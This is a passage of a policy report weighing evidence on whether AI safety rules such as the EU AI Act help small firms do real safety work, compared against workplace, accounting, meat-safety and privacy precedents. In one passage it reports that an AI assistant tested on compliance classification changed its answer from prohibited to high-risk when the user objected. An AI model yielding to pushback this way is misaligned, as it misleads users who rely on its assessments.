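These shares apply to a company that previously did none of the required work. A careful company already tests its product, so the law adds less testing, and paperwork makes up a larger share of the added work. The Commission reasoned similarly when it used the study's figures. Haataja and Bryson (2021) point out in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act* that it left out robustness and accuracy, which it treated as work that competent developers do anyway, and human oversight, which it treated mainly as a cost for the customers who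 use the system. That leaves about €10,800 per product, three-quarters of it for records and information.

A small firm that already runs the necessary safety tests may pay mainly to prove that its product is safe. A firm that has neglected those tests must pay for them too, so its bill would be larger, but more of the money would go toward making its product safer.

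## Do written requirements help small AI teams decide what safety work to do?

Cost estimates show roughly what a small firm might pay to comply, but not whether its staff would run better tests. Nobody appears to have published a study of how small firms' safety work changed after an AI safety rule took effect, compared with similar firms the rule did not cover. The EU's requirements for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet, so the current evidence consists of interviews, tests of guidance tools and companies' own accounts.

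### What direct evidence would look like

The comparison group matters because firms also change how they test for reasons unrelated to the rule. Suppose that makers of hiring tools in the EU spend an average of 40 hours a month on testing before the duties begin and 60 hours afterward. Over the same period, firms that sell similar tools only outside the EU go from 40 hours to 50, because new software has made testing easier. The rule then accounts for about 10 of the 20 extra hours. Researchers could make the same comparison for the number of safety staff, or the number of serious faults that firms repair before release.

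Firms often prepare for a rule before its deadline, so the first measurement has to come before they start. If a rule drives careless firms out of the market, the average amount of testing per firm rises even if none of the remaining firms has changed. Incident counts are harder to use because most small firms will have no serious incident in a given year, and a rule that requires reports also reveals incidents that firms would once have kept quiet.

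Researchers could test guidance sooner than they could test the law. A regulator could give a worked test plan to a randomly chosen half of the small firms that volunteered, then count the faults each half found over the next three months.

Existing research reviews do not fill the gap. For *The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors*, Enkhtaivan and Uwaoma (2026) selected 45 articles from 629 results in four academic databases. They conclude that smaller organizations face "prohibitive compliance costs and documentation burdens" that stifle experimentation. But their table of studies links only six papers to this theme, and none of the six titles mentions small firms. Two of the papers are overviews of AI in finance, and another is about job roles under a Saudi cybersecurity framework.

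Enkhtaivan and Uwaoma also recommend "compliance by design", which means dealing with legal and safety requirements from the start of development to avoid expensive rework. That could help a small team choose its tests early. They leave measuring how well the approach works to future research, so their review supports the idea that small firms find compliance hard but doesn't show what happens to those firms' safety work.

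### Signs that a rule can set priorities

The clearest statement in favor of the AI Act comes from Empion, whose products, like the invented CV tool, are for human resources. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews with companies and civil society groups. In one, Maria Zerhusen, Empion's head of research, said the company had expected the Act to affect it and had begun preparing early. It analyzed risks, validated its systems thoroughly, and built safety and testing mechanisms into their design.

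Zerhusen's account suggests that the prospect of a rule can prompt real safety work as well as paperwork. But Zerhusen also said Empion had always treated documentation as part of good engineering, so the company might have done much of the work anyway. It is also unclear how small Empion is, how much testing it added or what faults it found.

Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, found a similar response among some start-ups. They interviewed 23 organizations with five to 4,000 staff, including the model developer Mistral and the defense company Helsing. In mid-2023, before the AI Act became law, growing start-ups that worked in several high-risk industries had begun preparing for the expected technical standards. Earlier-stage start-ups struggled to plan, mainly because they had no clear timelines or detailed guidance. A firm with enough staff to interpret a general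 requirement may therefore act on it early, while a very small team may need someone else to turn it into tasks.

The two interview studies are not fully independent. Kilian worked on both, runs a company that tests AI systems, and sits on the board of the German AI Association, which supported the first study. Jäck works for the policy institute of the investor General Catalyst. Interviewees also knew that their answers might influence the rules, which gave companies more reason to complain. This makes Empion's remark that the requirements were "by no means unfeasible" somewhat more persuasive.

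Shared methods can save time even when no law requires them. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 AI experts that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. According to the paper, a lack of standardization makes safety methods slower, and therefore more expensive, to implement. Developers find several tools for the same job, and many do not work together. The problem is worse for teams that use open models, because suppliers of closed models usually include some safety features, such as filters for harmful content.

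This explains how a shared standard could help a small team, but the report gives no figures for the time or money lost. It attributes some of the challenges it lists to the AI Alliance, the industry group that also commented on NIST's draft guidance. The report also concerns standard tools, which companies can agree on without a mandate. The CV company gets content filters with its rented model, but those filters don't check whether the tool ranks applicants fairly.

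Start-ups have asked for more specific instructions. In the 2022 survey by appliedAI, most of those that wanted help with the AI Act were looking for expert knowledge through practical guidance, case studies or advice, and 76 wanted extra funding. *EU AI Act*, Whittaker's law-firm summary of the survey, also lists requests for templates, training, direct contact with policymakers and binding answers to specific questions. These requests show that founders did not know how to comply, but a founder might want a template mainly to finish the paperwork sooner, so they are not evidence that one would improve a product.

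### When a rule names a subject but not a test

A team first has to work out which duties apply to its product. For *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) built a web tool that takes users through the AI Act's risk classes with a series of questions. They watched 11 people classify real AI systems, then had another 67 use the tool alone. Twenty-one of the 67 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine people reported trouble deciding whether another EU product law covered their system and required an outside assessment.

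All the participants worked for one company with more than 100,000 employees, so they may have known more about regulation than a typical founder. But they classified their systems without help from the company's other experts, which is closer to how a small firm works. They opened definitions and examples more often than any other help. Only 9 percent of the 67 opened the contact details for an expert, but the group rated having an expert available as the most helpful feature. This suggests that good written examples could be enough for many cases, leaving scarce experts to deal with the hard ones.

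The CV company can easily classify its system because the AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, but choosing a test is harder. The companies that Kilian and colleagues interviewed were unsure what evidence would satisfy a regulator, especially for tests of bias and robustness. One manufacturing firm could document how it had developed its system but did not know which ways of checking the system's performance would be acceptable. A small team in that position has a reason to put its time into documentation it knows how to write instead of a test that a regulator might reject.

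Uncertainty about timing can also delay safety work. Doreen Soeder, head of compliance at the medical software company Tiplu, asked in an interview with Hacker and colleagues what the company had to do now and what it should postpone. Other interviewees described companies that deliberately put off full compliance until regulators were ready to enforce the Act. Zerhusen complained that firms that took the rules seriously were at a disadvantage because they spent money while others ignored the law.

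Another problem is that tests for ethnic bias may need sensitive data that privacy law restricts. The 2024 text of the AI Act allows some use of such data to detect bias, under strict conditions. But the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, told Hacker and colleagues that firms do not know how to balance the two laws. It warned that without clearer guidance, firms may be unable to prove that they meet the bias requirements even if they intend to. A clear procedure for complying with both laws would help these firms more than shorter forms would.

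### Will technical standards supply the missing detail?

Technical standards could give small firms much of the detail that the law leaves out. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them at the Commission's request. Once the EU formally publishes a reference to a standard, regulators presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies may use other methods, but they then have to show that those methods are good enough. Standards could specify which statistical properties of a data set are worth measuring in a given context (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A small team could then skip much of the search for a suitable test.

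Kilian and colleagues warned in March 2025 that the standards would arrive too late. They expected the standards in early 2026, six to eight months before the high-risk duties were then due to begin, but most of the companies they interviewed thought that putting even one standard into practice typically took 12 months. *Making digital regulation work*, a short post on the OECD's AI policy site about Kilian and colleagues' study, gives a range of six to 12 months.

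The 12-month estimate comes from companies' experience with other standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. CEN and CENELEC had about 35 pieces of work under way, but a company could work on several standards at once, and not all would apply to every product.

The duties for hiring tools are now postponed to 2 December 2027, so a company that needs a full year to prepare would have enough time only if the standards came out by 2 December 2026. The study's timetable put the votes on the bias and data quality standards in June 2026, so even a modest delay would use up much of the extra time.

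The post also estimates that applying the standards would cost SMEs at least about €200,000 a year. The study itself gives a wider range of €100,000 to €300,000, which comes from a few companies' forecasts:

- AI providers expected to pay about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, and to spend 10 to 20 percent of the founder's or managers' time on standards.
- A medical technology company expected certification to cost more than €200,000.
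- Legal technology companies gave figures of €200,000 to €300,000 a year.

These forecasts are much higher than the €71,400 in yearly costs that the European Commission's study estimated for a 50-person company. They may be too high, because the companies were pricing standards that were not yet final. The estimate of managers' time is a better guide to safety capacity than the totals are. Ten to 20 percent of a founder's five-day week is between half a day and a full day, and in a very small company the founder may also be the person who decides whether to fix a fault.

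Most small firms have had little say in what the standards require. Few of the companies in the study actively helped write them, and most of the small and medium-sized ones were involved rarely or irregularly. They blamed a lack of money, staff and knowledge, and several thought the process favored large corporations. According to *Status and challenges in the standardization of high risk requirements* (2024), a paper from Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, most of the companies the AI Act affects were outside the process and could not see the drafts.

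A committee of large companies could write standards that are less useful to small teams, because it might assume that every firm has a separate risk department or enough customer data to compare many groups. Kilian and colleagues propose a free website where any company can read and comment on drafts, along with funding for small firms to join the committees. The website would probably help more small teams than the funding would, because reading a draft takes much less time than attending meetings. It would also let them start on tests in the drafts that were unlikely to change.

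### What the existing aids do

Governments and nonprofits offer several kinds of help with the rules. Some mainly save a team writing or legal research, while others could help it choose its tests.

The EU's Code of Practice includes a model documentation form that lists what the maker of a general-purpose model should record, so the maker does not have to work out from the AI Act what regulators and customers may ask for. The invented 60-person laboratory could use this form. The CV company does not make a general-purpose model, so it would benefit only if its supplier passed on useful information, such as the model's known limits. The list of companies that signed the Code gives some idea of who has promised to use the form, but it does not show how much time the form saves or whether completing it leads anyone to run a missing test.

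The Act's shorter form for small makers of high-risk systems would help the CV company write its documentation, but the team could not learn how to test for bias from a box labeled "bias testing".

**Simplified quality management**, which the EU first offered to the smallest firms and later extended to others, reduces the work of designing and writing internal procedures. The saving could be large, because the Commission's study forecast that setting up a full system would be the biggest one-off cost, but the study did not measure what firms have saved. The effect on safety depends on which procedures a firm drops. A small team can discuss a fault without a formal meeting, but it still needs a reliable way to make sure someone repairs it.

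The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk answers questions about the Act, which can save a small firm a lawyer's fee or days of reading. South Korea's help desk received hundreds of questions after its AI law took effect, so companies do use such services. The number of questions does not show whether the answers changed what companies tested.

The Commission also offers an online compliance checker, where users answer questions about a product and get a list of the duties that may apply. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined this checker and 11 others in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. They ran six invented cases, including a CV-screening tool, through the eight checkers that use questionnaires. All eight produced a risk level and a list of obligations.

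The checkers were much less useful for planning safety work. Only four or five of the 12 covered the duties on risk management, data quality and robustness, the duties most likely to lead to a test. Questionnaires in which the next question depends on the user's last answer, such as the Commission's, left out those duties almost entirely. Of the 220 sentences in the reports with words such as "must" or "should", 168 gave the reader no steps to take.

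The reports also used a lot of cautious wording, such as "may" or "likely". It appeared in 65 percent of a report's sentences on average, and in 83 percent for the Commission's checker. Some caution is justified, because a duty can depend on facts that the tool does not have. Tao and colleagues suggest that a better report would state its current conclusion, name the missing fact and explain how that fact would change the answer. They still rated the Commission's checker among the three strongest overall.

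Such tools are clearly in demand. One checker, run by a nonprofit, had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, though the estimate does not include how many visitors came from small firms or what they did next. AI assistants may eventually give more detailed help, but one that Tao and colleagues tried classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. In another comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly answered a prompt that the older GPT-4o answered incorrectly. The researchers chose their 12 tools in September 2025, so assistants that run on current models may do better.

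A regulatory sandbox could remove the guesswork about whether a regulator will accept a test, because the firm can ask before it sells the product. In appliedAI's survey, start-ups hoped that sandboxes would offer shared data sets to evaluate systems and detect bias, a common evaluation grid, and specific advice on fixing whatever did not comply. Shared data would especially help the CV company, which may have too few applicants of some ages or backgrounds to test its tool properly.

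Other start-ups had doubts. One worried about revealing how it had solved technical problems, and another pointed out that an AI product needs paying customers, who "exist in the real world and not in sandboxes". These answers describe what founders wanted and feared in 2022, so they don't tell us how the sandboxes work. To show whether a sandbox improves safety, a regulator could publish how many small firms took part, how long they waited for advice, and which faults they found and fixed.

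METR's guide for laboratory staff, by Kodama and Chen, saves readers much of the work of comparing California's SB 53 with the EU's Code of Practice. It puts the reporting deadlines in short tables and cites the relevant legal passages. Under the Code, for example, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 10 days for a death.

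The summary also includes the Code's recommendation that evaluators get at least 20 business days with a model before release, along with enough computing power and, where appropriate, a version with few safeguards. The 60-person laboratory would therefore know to set aside about four weeks for testing. The guide does not cover the simpler ways of complying that the Code allows small companies, so the laboratory would still have to look those up. A reader could save hours, but Kodama and Chen give no data on how many people have used the guide or what they did differently. The guide also does not cover the CV company's duties, which come from other parts of the AI Act.

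### Turning one duty into a list of tests

The AI Act requires the CV company to examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination and to take suitable steps against them. It does not specify which groups to compare, how to measure a difference between them, or how large a difference is acceptable.

Even a law that requires a specific check can leave open how to do it. New York City requires yearly bias audits of some automated hiring tools. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) cites research by Lara Groves and colleagues, who argue that the law does not clearly define an independent auditor and lets companies decide the audits' scope and methods.

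Suppose the CV company gives its two safety staff three weeks for this duty, or 30 person-days in total. Without a template, they start by reading the law and research on fairness. They have to choose among several measures, and may settle on whichever one suits the data they already have. With a worked plan for hiring tools, they could start with four tests:

1. Compare how often the tool shortlists women and men, and applicants of different ages.
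2. Change only the name on a CV, so that it suggests a different sex or ethnic background, and check whether the score changes.
3. Add a two-year career break to a CV and check how far it falls in the ranking.
4. Repeat the first three tests whenever the supplier updates the rented AI model.

For the first test, imagine 1,000 past applications for similar jobs, 400 from women and 600 from men. The tool shortlists 60 of the women (15 percent) and 120 of the men (20 percent), so the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's. Under a traditional rule of thumb in American employment practice, a figure below 80 percent is a warning sign. A template could suggest investigating when the figure falls below that threshold, although the rule is not part of the AI Act.

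The gap does not prove the tool is unfair, because the applicants may have had different qualifications. The second and third tests help find the cause because they keep qualifications the same. The name test also gives some information about ethnic bias without requiring the company to record real applicants' ethnicity.

A good template would also include a warning about small samples. If only 40 applicants were over 55 and the tool shortlisted six of them, their rate would also be 15 percent. Shortlisting two more would raise it to 20 percent, so the team would need more data before drawing a conclusion.

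The next table shows how the 30 days might go, using invented figures. It assumes the documentation form asks for results but does not suggest any tests.

| Person-days | No template | Documentation form only | Worked test plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing groups, measures and warning levels | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Preparing test data | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Running the tests | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Writing up the results | 5 | 2 | 2 |
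| Left for repairs | 5 | 8 | 17 |

Suppose the tests show that the tool penalizes career breaks, which puts many mothers at a disadvantage. If the repair takes 10 days, only the team with the worked plan can finish it within the three weeks. The team with the documentation form saves three days of writing but is still two days short.

A template could also lead the team to miss the problem. If the template left out career breaks, the company could pass every listed test and still rank mothers unfairly. A team without a template might have found the fault during its 10 days of thinking about how its product could go wrong. The company could reduce that risk by spending a few of the days it saved on tests of its own.

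## What happened to small firms under safety and disclosure rules in other industries?

For older rules, researchers have made the comparisons that nobody has yet made for AI. The cases below concern workplace injuries, company accounts, contaminated meat and personal data. They differ in how easily an outsider could measure the harm, which affects how much we can learn from each about AI.

### Random safety inspections in California

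Safety inspectors often visit a workplace just after an accident. Injuries tend to fall after a bad year anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison makes inspections look more effective than they are. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect, which avoided this problem. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 others in the same industries and regions.

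The firms each had a single site and at least ten employees, with an average of 34, about as many as the hypothetical company that ranks CVs. According to Levine's testimony to Congress (2012), inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injury claims by 26 percent, and the improvement lasted at least five years. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

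The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales, but their estimate for jobs was more precise. The likely change in employment was between a 0.5 percent fall and a 5.8 percent rise, so a large loss of jobs is improbable. The likely change in sales was between an 8.4 percent fall and an 8.8 percent rise, so some firms' sales may have suffered.

Levine and colleagues used insurance claims to count injuries, rather than firms' own logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs. In the late 1980s, very large factories' reported injury rates more than doubled after the federal agency fined a few of them for poor record-keeping. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own incident reports could similarly mistake fuller reporting for a rise in incidents.

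The researchers chose the comparison firms by matching rather than at random because they did not have the full list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn firms to inspect. A Department of Labor review therefore rated the evidence of cause and effect as moderate, although injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

Both groups had the same legal duties, so the study measures the added effect of an inspection rather than the effect of the rule itself. It also excludes what firms had already spent on compliance. Levine suggests that an inspector may get a firm to fix a violation, tell it something it did not know, or make it more alert. A small AI company without a safety specialist might benefit in the same ways.

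But a workplace inspector can see that a machine has no guard, and experts have long known that such machines injure hands. An inspector could test a tool that scores CVs almost as directly, by changing the names on the CVs and checking whether the scores change. Testing whether a general-purpose model could help someone make a biological weapon would be much harder. A disaster involving such a weapon may never occur, so a regulator could not count claims each year to find out whether inspections worked.

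### Audits of financial controls

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals, is closer to the new laws on frontier AI. Section 404 of the act makes managers of public companies assess their internal controls, the procedures that prevent fraud and errors in the accounts. An outside auditor must then judge whether those controls work. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies, notes that the act did not prescribe particular controls. A company could even keep weak ones if it disclosed them. California's SB 53 similarly lets a large developer design its own safety framework but requires the developer to publish it.

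The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let companies delay compliance with Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) if their public float, the value of the stock held by outside shareholders, was less than $75 million. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies just above and just below this threshold. Some companies had deliberately kept their float low, which would have distorted the comparison, so Iliev predicted each company's 2004 float from its 2002 float, which companies did not yet have a reason to manipulate.

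Compliance raised audit fees by 86 percent, according to Coates and Srinivasan's summary. For an average company in the sample, which had a market value of $135 million, the increase was about $528,000, or roughly 0.4 percent of the company's value, in a single year. Companies that complied reported their earnings more cautiously, as Congress had intended, but Iliev found that compliance reduced small firms' market value on balance.

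The first year may have been unusually expensive. In 2007, the body that oversees auditors let them concentrate on the greatest risks and adjust their work to a company's size. Most companies in a later SEC survey said the change had cut costs by at least a quarter. But McCallen and colleagues, summarizing their study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, report that the savings did not last. They compared companies on either side of the threshold, with floats of $25 million to $125 million, from 2004 to 2015. Companies that needed an auditor to check their controls had audit fees 50 percent higher and overheads 25 percent higher, on average. The gap narrowed in 2009 and 2010, then widened again after regulators pressed auditors to test controls more thoroughly.

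McCallen and colleagues found no evidence that the auditor's check made accounts more reliable. They measured reliability by later corrections to the accounts and unusual accounting adjustments, both of which can miss undiscovered fraud. In a 2013 government survey of companies that Coates and Srinivasan describe, 80 percent of respondents thought the check improved their controls. Company directors in an interview study said the act had given audit committees more authority, but worried that attention to compliance came at the expense of managing risk properly. A two-person AI safety team might fear that compliance would displace its safety work in the same way, though the directors were describing an impression rather than recorded hours.

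Small companies already paid far more for audits, relative to revenue, than large ones, and the reports on internal controls introduced by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act seem to have widened the gap. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reproduces government figures for 2004. Among companies worth up to $75 million, the median audit fee was 1.14 percent of revenue for those that filed a report on their controls and 0.79 percent for those that did not. Among companies worth more than $1 billion, the figures were 0.13 and 0.07 percent.

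Accounting fraud was a familiar danger and auditors had established methods for checking accounts, yet researchers still disagree about whether the section 404 audits improved them. Auditors of AI safety frameworks have less experience and fewer agreed tests, which is a reason to doubt that auditing a small developer's written procedures would, by itself, make its model safer. The Illinois audit rule applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so small firms avoid this cost.

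### Companies that stayed small to keep an exemption

Exempting small firms can discourage them from growing. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) studied how companies behaved once staying below $75 million let them delay compliance. They compared exempt companies with covered ones worth less than $150 million, and checked whether the difference between the two groups had changed since 1999–2001. The covered companies were a useful comparison because they had little chance of becoming exempt. Until December 2005, they could leave the stricter category only if their revenue and float both stayed below $25 million for two years.

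In a 2008 draft of the paper, Gao and colleagues report that the delay made exempt companies 8.5 percentage points more likely to remain below the threshold. These companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings in the second quarter of the financial year. Under the SEC's rules, their float was measured at the end of that quarter. Managers may have wanted to save their shareholders money or to avoid scrutiny of their own conduct, but the study cannot distinguish between these motives.

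A larger data set suggests that some companies did keep their floats below $75 million to avoid the rule, but that this was not common. Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, used floats from company filings for 1993 to 2015 to estimate how many would have fallen just below $75 million without the rule. From 2003 on, 151 more floats fell in that range than the 1,121 expected, an excess of about 13 percent. Nearly all of the excess came before 2010, the year Congress made the exemption permanent. Dharmapala doubts that the burden was as large as critics claimed, but acknowledges that companies may have stayed above the threshold because reducing their float was also expensive.

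Ewens, Xiao and Xu read similar evidence differently. They found companies clustering below three size thresholds and concluded, in a piece published by the Cato Institute, that this is compelling evidence of regulatory costs. But their estimates in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021) are 10 to 70 percent lower than those of earlier studies and surveys. One reason is that they measure net costs, since a company that gains something from a rule has less reason to avoid it, while surveys tend to cover only the cost of compliance.

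An exemption can also cost money. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, calculated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. They also estimated that one cost of the exemption, from some companies misreporting the state of their controls, was $719 million. This is in tension with McCallen and colleagues' finding that the audits had no benefit, but the two studies measure different things. Neither study establishes whether the exemption was a good idea.

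AI developers could avoid a compute threshold more easily than these companies avoided theirs. The companies' threshold depended on share price, which moves for many reasons, but a developer knows how many operations it has used and can stop at 9.9 x 10^25 to stay under a threshold of 10^26. A small developer has more reason to stop just short of Europe's threshold than California's, because Europe's brings testing and security duties. Stopping may make a model less capable and therefore less dangerous, whereas paying out cash to stay below $75 million did not improve a company's accounts.

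### Written hazard plans for meat plants

American meat safety rules are the closest precedent for requiring very small firms to write down how they will control a risk. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the federal meat inspector, issued them in 1996. They required each plant to use a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), which meant identifying where contamination could occur, setting controls there and keeping records showing that the controls worked. The rules also limited how often samples could test positive for Salmonella, so a plant could not comply just by writing a good plan.

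FSIS phased in the plans by plant size. Plants with at least 500 employees had to comply by January 1998, and those with 10 to 499 by January 1999. Plants with fewer than 10 employees, or less than $2.5 million in sales, had until January 2000. Muth, Karns and colleagues (2002), in *Exit of Meat Slaughter Plants During Implementation of the PR/HACCP Regulations*, counted the red meat plants that left the industry, including those that stopped slaughtering but kept processing meat.

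| Plant size | Left, 1993–1996 | Left, 1996–early 2000 | Entered, 1993–1996 | Entered, 1996–early 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 12.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% | 13.0% |
| Small | 16.4% | 17.0% | 6.6% | 6.4% |
| Large | 3.4% | 1.6% | 11.9% | 0% |

The second period was longer by up to a year, so more plants would have left during it anyway. The yearly exit rate for small plants may not have risen. Very small plants left faster, but new ones also opened faster, probably because the economy was strong. A later study, *Did the pathogen reduction and hazard analysis and critical control points regulation* (Muth, Wohlgenant and Karns, 2007), found that very small and small meat plants were more likely to leave while the rule was being introduced than before, and less likely afterward. Some may have left earlier than they otherwise would have. The rule had little effect on exits in poultry during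 the same years.

Muth and colleagues also conducted 27 interviews, with plant managers, officials and trade associations among others. Some large plants had hired as many as 20 quality control staff. The smallest plants typically gave an existing employee, often the owner, about an extra hour of work a day. That is roughly an eighth of one person's time, or 1.5 person-months a year, much less than the eight person-months in the earlier invented budget for an AI safety team. But many smaller plants stopped making specialty, seasonal and ethnic products because each would have needed its own plan. A small AI company with several high-risk products might drop some of them for the same reason.

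The government had underestimated the cost. FSIS had predicted $1 billion to $1.2 billion over 20 years. A survey by the USDA Economic Research Service found that plants spent $570 million on one-off costs and $380 million every year, which would come to about $8 billion over 20 years without discounting. According to the research service, part of the gap arose because FSIS had counted planning, records, testing and equipment, but not the workers needed to stay in compliance. On average, the rule still added only about a third of a cent per pound of beef or poultry, though small plants paid much more per pound.

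The evidence that the rule reduced contamination is encouraging but limited. Restaurant Business reported that 10.2 percent of chicken samples from plants of all sizes tested positive for Salmonella in 1998–2000, compared with 20 percent before the rule. The rate at small plants fell to 13.9 percent within six months, according to the agriculture secretary in Supermarket News' *HACCP PLAN WORKING AT SMALL PLANTS*. But WATTAgNet reported that another government office had warned that the earlier survey sampled carcasses differently. FSIS wrote only that the differences "may reflect" the new plans.

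Buyers, including restaurant chains, were also demanding cleaner meat. In *The Economic Forces Driving Food Safety Quality in Meat and Poultry*, Ollinger and Moore (2008) estimated that if regulation and private efforts increased by the same amount, private efforts would account for about 80 percent of the resulting fall in Salmonella and regulation for about 20 percent. Fewer positive samples may not mean fewer sick people. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed a newer poultry rule, notes that illnesses did not fall along with contamination.

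Some of the plants that closed may have been the dirtier ones. The USDA Economic Research Service found that in the years before the HACCP rule, processing plants with poor sanitation were more likely to leave the industry, and so were large slaughter plants. It also found that sanitation took about the same share of costs at large and small plants, which suggests that small plants' disadvantage under HACCP came partly from the new requirements and not from sanitation itself.

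Salmonella was a well-understood hazard, and a laboratory could detect it cheaply without relying on the plant's paperwork. The EU's AI Act also requires small makers of high-risk systems to have a written process, but it sets no limit on outcomes such as the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates. A regulator could still test hiring tools itself, as the meat inspectors tested carcasses. No such simple test exists for most of the severe risks in frontier safety frameworks.

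### Less data under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed how organizations use personal data since 2018. It covers software companies of every size, so many of the small firms that the AI Act reaches already have to follow it. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares European companies with similar American ones before and after the regulation.

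Demirer and colleagues found that the European companies cut their data storage by 26 percent and their data processing by 15 percent, relative to the American ones. That was equivalent to a 22 percent rise in the cost of data. Production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent, because data is a small part of most companies' spending.

An AI company may depend far more heavily on data. If data made up a tenth of its costs, a 22 percent increase in data costs would raise its total costs by about 2.2 percent. The average also doesn't show how the burden varies with firm size. Fixed costs, such as legal fees a firm must pay before it can collect any data, would weigh most on small firms.

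These figures do not measure privacy, which the law was meant to protect. Storing less data probably reduces the damage from a leak, but the reduction in storage does not show how many leaks or misuses of data the GDPR prevented. Companies' spending, investment and market share are much easier to measure than privacy, so a law can appear only to do harm even if people value the protection. Studies of AI rules could easily make the same omission by counting delayed launches but not the applicants whom a fairer tool no longer rejects.

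### Where the cases agree and disagree

| Rule | What firms had to do | How outsiders could check | Effect on the harm | Effect on small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California workplace inspections | Follow existing safety rules | Visits and insurance claims | 9.4% fewer injuries | No detectable loss of jobs or sales |
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 404 | Assess their own controls and pay an auditor to check them | Audits and later corrections to accounts | Disputed | Much higher audit fees |
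| HACCP | Write and follow a plan, and meet Salmonella limits | Laboratory tests | Probably less contamination, with an uncertain share due to the rule | More exits among very small meat plants during the phase-in |
| GDPR | Limit and protect their use of personal data | Complaints and investigations | Less data stored; privacy itself not measured | Small average cost for all firms, probably uneven |

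The evidence of a safety benefit is strongest where someone outside the company could observe the hazard directly. It is weakest for section 404, where auditors mostly examined procedures. This may be partly because injuries are easier to count than prevented fraud. But it is also harder for a company to satisfy a regulator with documents alone if the regulator can test the product.

Small firms generally paid more relative to their size, but they did not always close. The California study found no sign of extra closures, while the meat rule (HACCP) coincided with more exits in one industry but not in another. Inspections enforce duties that firms should already have budgeted for, whereas HACCP introduced new ones, so the California result does not show that a new AI mandate would be harmless. Exits are also hard to interpret. Eric Talley, who studied small companies' departure from the stock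 market after Sarbanes-Oxley, told USC Gould School of Law that the act might have burdened entrepreneurs or might have protected investors by driving out companies with accounting problems.

The meat studies offer a reason not to tell small firms exactly what to do. *The Direct and Indirect Costs of Food-Safety Regulation* (2009), which uses a national survey of plants, reports that tasks the government prescribed cost 160 to 500 percent more than letting plants choose their own technology to meet a standard, except in chicken slaughter. Yet small AI companies have asked for more specific instructions. A regulator could address both concerns by publishing a detailed method that any firm may use and accepting other methods that achieve the same result. The regulator and the firms would need to be able to measure that result, as they can for Salmonella and could for hiring tools.

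Disclosure also seems to work better when it gives buyers results they can compare. Ollinger and Rhodes (2017), in *Regulation, Market Signals, and the Provision of Food Safety*, found that publishing the safety performance of individual poultry plants was associated with fewer positive Salmonella samples between 2006 and 2014. The correlation does not prove that publication caused the improvement, but a restaurant chain can easily act on the published results. An employer choosing between two CV tools would likewise learn more from their published scores on a common bias test than from the companies' descriptions of how they manage risk.
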